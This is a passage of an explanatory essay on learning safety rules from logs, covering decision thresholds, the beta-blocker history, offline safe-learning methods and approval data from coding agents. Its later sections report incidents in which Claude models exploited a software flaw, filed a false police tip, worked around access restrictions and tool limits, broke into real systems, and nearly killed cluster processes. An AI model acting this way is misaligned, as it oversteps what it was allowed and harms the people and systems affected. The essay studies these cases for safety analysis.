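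q × c_under > (1 − q) × c_over

and therefore if

q > q* = c_over / (c_over + c_under)

Suppose that waiting when a forced restart would have been harmless wastes one hour of work, and that causing an outage wastes 19 hours. The threshold q* is then 1/20, or 5%. About 1% of sessions have an outage even without a forced restart, so if a forced restart never prevents one, the company should forbid forced restarts when the outage rate after them would exceed about 6%.

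At face value, the log gives a rate of 2%, so the agent should be free to force restarts. With a Γ of 2, the highest possible rate is 3.9% and the verdict does not change. Once Γ reaches about 3.1, the highest possible rate passes 6% and the log alone is not enough to reach a verdict. This threshold is worth reporting because people who know the work can judge whether hidden context is that strong. Any engineer would say that draining changes the odds of a forced restart by much more than a factor of three.

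If the range includes the threshold, the decision depends on how the company treats uncertainty. A company that plans for the worst case would forbid the act. It could instead minimize the largest possible loss from a wrong decision. The expected loss from permitting the act exceeds that from forbidding it by (q − q*) × (c_over + c_under), so this rule forbids the act when the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. The rule permits forced restarts at a Γ of 5, where the midpoint is about 5%, and forbids them at a Γ of 10, where it is nearly 10%.

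When a harm is very severe, the threshold is so low that a log rarely contains enough evidence to show that an act is safe. If deleting the wrong backup is 10,000 times as bad as keeping one needlessly, q* is about 0.01%. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 deletions without harm to bring the upper limit on the rate of harm down to that level, assuming no hidden context.

Injecting adrenaline into fingers and toes is a rare case with a lot of evidence. There was no confirmed loss of a finger or toe in 200,000 injections, so by the rule of three the risk is below 0.0015%. Even at that limit, a ban would do less harm than allowing the injections only if losing a finger were more than about 67,000 times as bad as going without adrenaline needlessly. But the limit does not apply to patients with poor blood flow, because surgeons had left many of them out.

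The same threshold can also lead to different verdicts in different situations. A forced restart adds 59 percentage points to the risk of an outage on a loaded server, far above the threshold, but adds nothing on a drained server, where forbidding it only wastes time. An agent that cannot tell whether a server is loaded or drained should forbid forced restarts on both, which wastes one hour for every drained server it could have restarted safely.

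## Evidence that has to come from outside the log

Until the late 1990s, ordinary medical records could hardly have shown that beta-blockers save the lives of people with heart failure, because doctors avoided prescribing them to these patients. Beta-blockers reduce the effect of adrenaline and related hormones on the heart. In heart failure the heart already pumps too weakly, and textbooks taught that beta-blockers weaken each beat, slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Lorenz and Ravens (2025), in *Finn Waagstein and the paradigm shift in the treatment of heart failure*, write that a medical student who suggested the treatment in the 1960s would have failed the pharmacology exam.

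The Swedish cardiologist Finn Waagstein came to doubt the rule after experiments on rat hearts. When a coronary artery was blocked, the hearts released large amounts of adrenaline-like hormones, and he suspected that the same hormones were harming his patients. One night in 1972, he gave small, repeated doses of a beta-blocker to a patient with heart failure whom oxygen, morphine and diuretics had not helped. The patient's heart rate fell from 120 to 70, and the fluid in the lungs began to clear within minutes. Waagstein and his colleagues then added beta-blockers to the usual drugs of seven people with advanced heart failure for an average of 5.4 months, and all seven improved.

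Other cardiologists called the researchers irresponsible and "insane", and attributed later improvements to spontaneous recovery. Money for a large trial was hard to find. Drug companies sold beta-blockers for high blood pressure and worried about the drugs' reputation, while ACE inhibitors, a newer class of heart drug, drew most of the interest. Researchers did run large trials of beta-blockers after heart attacks, but excluded people with severe heart failure, so the trials had the same gap as the medical records.

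The main trials finally came in the 1990s. Tkaczyszyn, Kapłon-Cieślicka and colleagues (2026), in *Landmark clinical trials shaping contemporary guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure*, give these results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Trial | Drug | Patients | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIBIS-I (1994) | Bisoprolol | 641 | 53 | 67 | 0.80 (0.56–1.15) |
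| CIBIS-II (1999) | Bisoprolol | 2,647 | 156 | 228 | 0.66 (0.54–0.81) |
| MERIT-HF (1999) | Metoprolol | 3,991 | 145 | 217 | 0.66 (0.53–0.81) |
| COPERNICUS (2001) | Carvedilol | 2,289 | 130 | 190 | 0.65 (0.52–0.81) |
| BEST (2001) | Bucindolol | 2,708 | 411 | 449 | 0.90 (0.78–1.02) |

CIBIS-I was too small to settle the question. Three of the later trials each found about a third fewer deaths. One of them, COPERNICUS, studied patients with severe heart failure, for whom the old rule had seemed most necessary.

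The opposite rule, "give beta-blockers to everyone with heart failure", would also be wrong. The beta-blocker bucindolol did not clearly reduce deaths, and the benefit of beta-blockers is doubtful in patients whose hearts still pump out a normal share of their blood with each beat. The dose and how the drug is given also matter. Waagstein always insisted on raising the dose slowly, and a 2012 European guideline on heart attacks recommended beta-blocker tablets for patients with heart failure but restricted injections to patients with no signs of it. A log that recorded only "beta-blocker given" would group together treatments with different risks.

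A system that learned from the records of 100,000 heart failure patients in 1985 would have correctly inferred that doctors had a rule against beta-blockers, but it would have had almost no outcomes from which to judge the rule. Another ten years of doctors following the rule would have made it look better established without adding any evidence that it prevented deaths. Enough doctors broke the rule against metformin for researchers to count the outcomes, but for beta-blockers researchers had to run trials to produce them.

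### Experiments that can be undone

Before the large trials, Waagstein's group answered the objection about spontaneous recovery with a small withdrawal study. Patients improved on a beta-blocker, got worse when the doctors stopped it, and improved again after it was restarted. Spontaneous recovery would not explain why the symptoms followed the drug. The design also compares each patient with themselves, which removes the effect of hidden context that stays constant.

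Such experiments can only measure effects that appear quickly and wear off. They can't show whether a treatment prevents deaths, and patients who feel better on it may not live longer. According to Lorenz and Ravens, some drugs that strengthen the heartbeat proved harmful in the long term, although they would seem the obvious remedy for a weak heart. A short withdrawal study could easily have missed that harm.

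Reversible experiments are often easier with software. In the restart example, the company could copy a server, replay recorded traffic to the copy and force a restart there, rather than wait for engineers to break the rule on loaded servers. If the true risk of an outage is 60%, the chance that ten such tests all pass is about 1 in 10,000. But if the real outages happen because users keep resending their requests, and the replayed traffic doesn't do that, the tests will make the restart look too safe.

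### Simulated violations

When even a test is too dangerous or expensive, a program can simulate the forbidden act. CF-KKT does this by altering what experts did and treating any alteration that earns more reward as forbidden. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROCO, a method that starts from a safety rule stated in words.

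PROCO is for logs with few or no violations. Xue and colleagues give the example of a robot whose operators stop it whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. Its last recorded position is safe, but without the operators its momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. An algorithm that has seen only safe positions has no reason to avoid that one. PROCO deals with this in five steps:

1. Give a language model a description of the task and the safety rule. Ask it to write a program that labels states as safe or unsafe and is stricter than the rule requires.
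2. Test the program on up to 100 recorded violations, all of which it must catch, and on the safe data, of which it may flag only a limited share. If it fails, give the language model the results and ask again.
3. Learn from the log how the system moves.
4. Simulate short runs from recorded states, with some random variation in the acts, and keep the runs that reach an unsafe state.
5. Use these runs to estimate which states still leave a way out, then train a policy on the original log that avoids the others.

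The quantity estimated in the last step is

V(x) = min over policies of [max over t of h(xₜ)]

where h is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. If V(x) is positive, x lies in the backward reachable tube, because even the best policy starting there ends in a violation. The strict labels in the first step help because the simulation then needs fewer steps to reach an "unsafe" state, and its errors grow with every step.

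Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods and tested them on 17 simulated robot tasks, after removing all the violations from the training data:

| Method | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Average reward without | Average reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The gain in safety is large, but the robots earned much less reward. On a scale from 0 for the worst run in the original data to 1 for the best, FISOR with PROCO scored close to 0 on several tasks. The robots could have earned some of the lost reward only by breaking the rule, but they probably also avoided a lot of harmless behaviour.

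PROCO needs someone to state the rule first, so it does not discover prohibitions. Given a heart failure textbook from 1985, a language model would label patients on beta-blockers as unsafe, and the simulation would generate thousands of imaginary violations that agreed with the textbook. Simulation can show what a correct rule implies in situations missing from the log, but not whether the rule is correct.

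### Work that someone marked as bad

People can often tell that a piece of work went badly without being able to say which step was wrong. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses this kind of judgement. It learns from 50 whole trajectories marked as bad and 200 unmarked ones, some good and some bad, with no record of rewards or of which steps broke a rule.

The method repeatedly draws a group of K bad trajectories and a group of K unmarked ones. It adjusts an estimated cost for each pair of situation and act until the bad group has the higher average total. This works if the unmarked group contains some good trajectories. If a share α of the unmarked trajectories is good, the probability that the group contains at least one is

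1 − (1 − α)^K

Even if only 5% were good, a group of 64 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. The method then imitates the unmarked trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high estimated cost.

On six simulated tasks, the median safety score was 3.7 times better than the best earlier method's. The advantage was clearest on the three tasks with a speed limit, but an older method was safer on one of the three navigation tasks. The tests were easier than real use would be, because Burnwal and colleagues chose the bad trajectories using the simulator's true costs. Their proof assumes that all bad trajectories have about the same cost, so it does not cover cases that mix small lapses with disasters.

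In practice, people would probably mark work as bad because it ended badly, which would bring back confounding by indication. In the invented log, engineers forced restarts only on servers that were about to fail. If a manager marked every session with an outage, forced restarts would appear in half of the marked sessions but in only 1% of all sessions. The method would learn that forced restarts are bad, although they prevented 40 outages. To avoid this, the marks would have to come from someone who judged the decision by what the engineer knew at the time.

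### Asking the people who know the rule

A log contains only the situations that happened to arise. In active constraint learning, the algorithm chooses situations for a demonstrator to act in. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* keeps a statistical model of where the forbidden region might be and how uncertain each part of its boundary is. It picks the most uncertain point on the boundary, then chooses a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted route should run along the boundary there. The demonstrator supplies that route, and the method updates the model and repeats the process.

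For a simulated vehicle with three differently shaped forbidden regions, the method classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of 2,500 test points correctly. With randomly chosen starts and goals, the figures were 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92%. Random selection raised the number of errors for the third shape from 11 to 127. But the demonstrations came from a computer solver that always found a route no small change would improve. People are less consistent, and they may be more careful than usual when they know someone is studying them.

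This approach could fill the empty cell in the restart log, which had no forced restarts on loaded servers with spare machines. The company could describe such a server to its engineers and ask what they would do. If half of them would force a restart without a rule, five independent refusals would multiply the odds of a rule by 32. However, the answers would reveal only what rule the engineers follow, not whether that rule is correct. Cardiologists in 1985 would have refused to give beta-blockers every time, and the algorithm would have learned their mistaken rule very accurately.

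Asking people for their reasons, or reading the reasons in written rules, provides predictions that someone can check, which more demonstrations cannot do. The textbooks' reason for withholding beta-blockers implied that a patient with heart failure would get worse soon after a dose, but Waagstein's first patients got better. If he had only had a count of prescriptions, he would have had nothing to test. Similarly, surgeons avoided adrenaline in fingers because they feared tissue death, and researchers could look for cases of it.

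Written rules are biased too, because people often write them for convenience. Claude Code, a coding agent, used to ask its users by default before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. It also reports that 5% allowed every command, and that another 43% had rules such as "allow anything in Python", which amount to nearly the same thing. These users were probably tired of being asked, but a learner that took their rules literally would conclude that they didn't mind an agent deleting their files.

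### Incident reports

Reports of accidents cover the acts that a log of careful work lacks. Drug regulators have long collected such reports from doctors and patients who suspect a side effect. The difficulty is that nobody knows how many people took the drug without harm, or how many were harmed and didn't report it. The expected number of reports is

reports = N × r × s

where N is the number of times people took the drug, r is the risk and s is the share of harms that someone reports. Thirty reports could mean 1,000 uses with a 3% risk and complete reporting, or a million uses with a 0.03% risk and one harm in ten reported.

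Analysts partly avoid this problem by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose that a company has 200 reports about forced restarts, 60 of which concern outages, and 1,000 reports about other acts, 100 of which do. The reporting odds ratio is

(60/140) / (100/900) ≈ 3.9

The unknown N cancels out of the ratio, but the reporting share cancels only if engineers' readiness to report outages, relative to other problems, is the same after a forced restart as after any other act. A memo warning about forced restarts would probably make engineers readier to report outages that follow them, which would raise the ratio. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate an act, but it doesn't measure how risky the act is.

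Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an incident record for AI agents, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups the cases into four kinds: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. In one case, the sensitive form was a tip to a police department about a homicide. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

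Records of human office work, however large, are unlikely to contain a false murder tip sent during a software test, so the incident supplies a case they would have missed. Nobody had needed a rule against it, and submitting a web form is common and usually harmless. But Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which situations a prohibition should cover. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting web access in all its internal tests. This very broad prohibition also stops a great deal of harmless browsing, which may be acceptable until the company can separate harmless browsing from harmful.

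Searching every record, instead of waiting for reports, gives a total against which incidents can be counted. Anthropic did this for a separate and more serious group of incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents but missed a batch of affected transcripts. A wider search found a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the size of the full search.

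Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 in 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than 1 in 100 million. The rates differ by a factor of about 2,500 because the denominators count different things. The first scan covered cybersecurity tests in which the model was thought to have internet access, so most of those transcripts included an opportunity for a break-in, whereas most of the 481 million presumably did not. The first rate is therefore the better guide to what a model does when it gets the chance.

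In the same incidents, the models themselves also lacked context. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An attack that would have been part of the exercise in a simulation was therefore a real break-in. A rule against attacking real systems would not have been enough by itself, because the models had false information about which systems were real.

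Near misses are more common than accidents and do less harm. At Anthropic, an automatic check stopped Claude from killing processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and from making deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Such a record shows what an agent will attempt, but the harm has to be estimated because the check prevented it.

### What an approval is worth

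Coding agents produce another kind of record whenever they ask permission. Each answer looks like a direct judgement on an act, which a log of ordinary work lacks. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The 97% approval rate has two possible explanations. Most commands may be safe, in which case users are right to approve them, or users may be clicking "yes" without reading. The approvals look the same in the log either way. To distinguish the two, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if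 approving had become a habit.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an answer is worth as evidence. If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by

0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.12

If 1% of all commands were dangerous, 0.9% of the approved ones would be too. A refusal is more informative because it multiplies the odds of danger by 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5. But only about 4% of refused commands would be dangerous, because people also refuse commands that are merely unhelpful. An agent would therefore learn almost nothing about danger by treating approvals as permission, and it would forbid mostly harmless acts if it treated every refusal as a prohibition.

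The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, since their own code was not at risk. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change that now lets an automatic check make most of these decisions by default. But ordinary users have shown signs of the same fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, so the record of approvals leaves out many of the people least inclined to read the requests.

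Interruptions may be a better signal. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also stopped the agent more often, particularly when something seemed unusual. A user who steps in without being asked has at least been paying attention. But the absence of an interruption, like any other absence in a log, counts as evidence only if the user was watching and would have known what to stop.

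The automatic check caught 89% of the planted commands. It looks for acts that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, rather than learning what is acceptable by counting approvals. People chose those criteria by thinking about which harms matter. But the test used commands that were dangerous in ways its designers already recognised, so the 89% gives little evidence of how well the check would catch harms that nobody has yet thought of.
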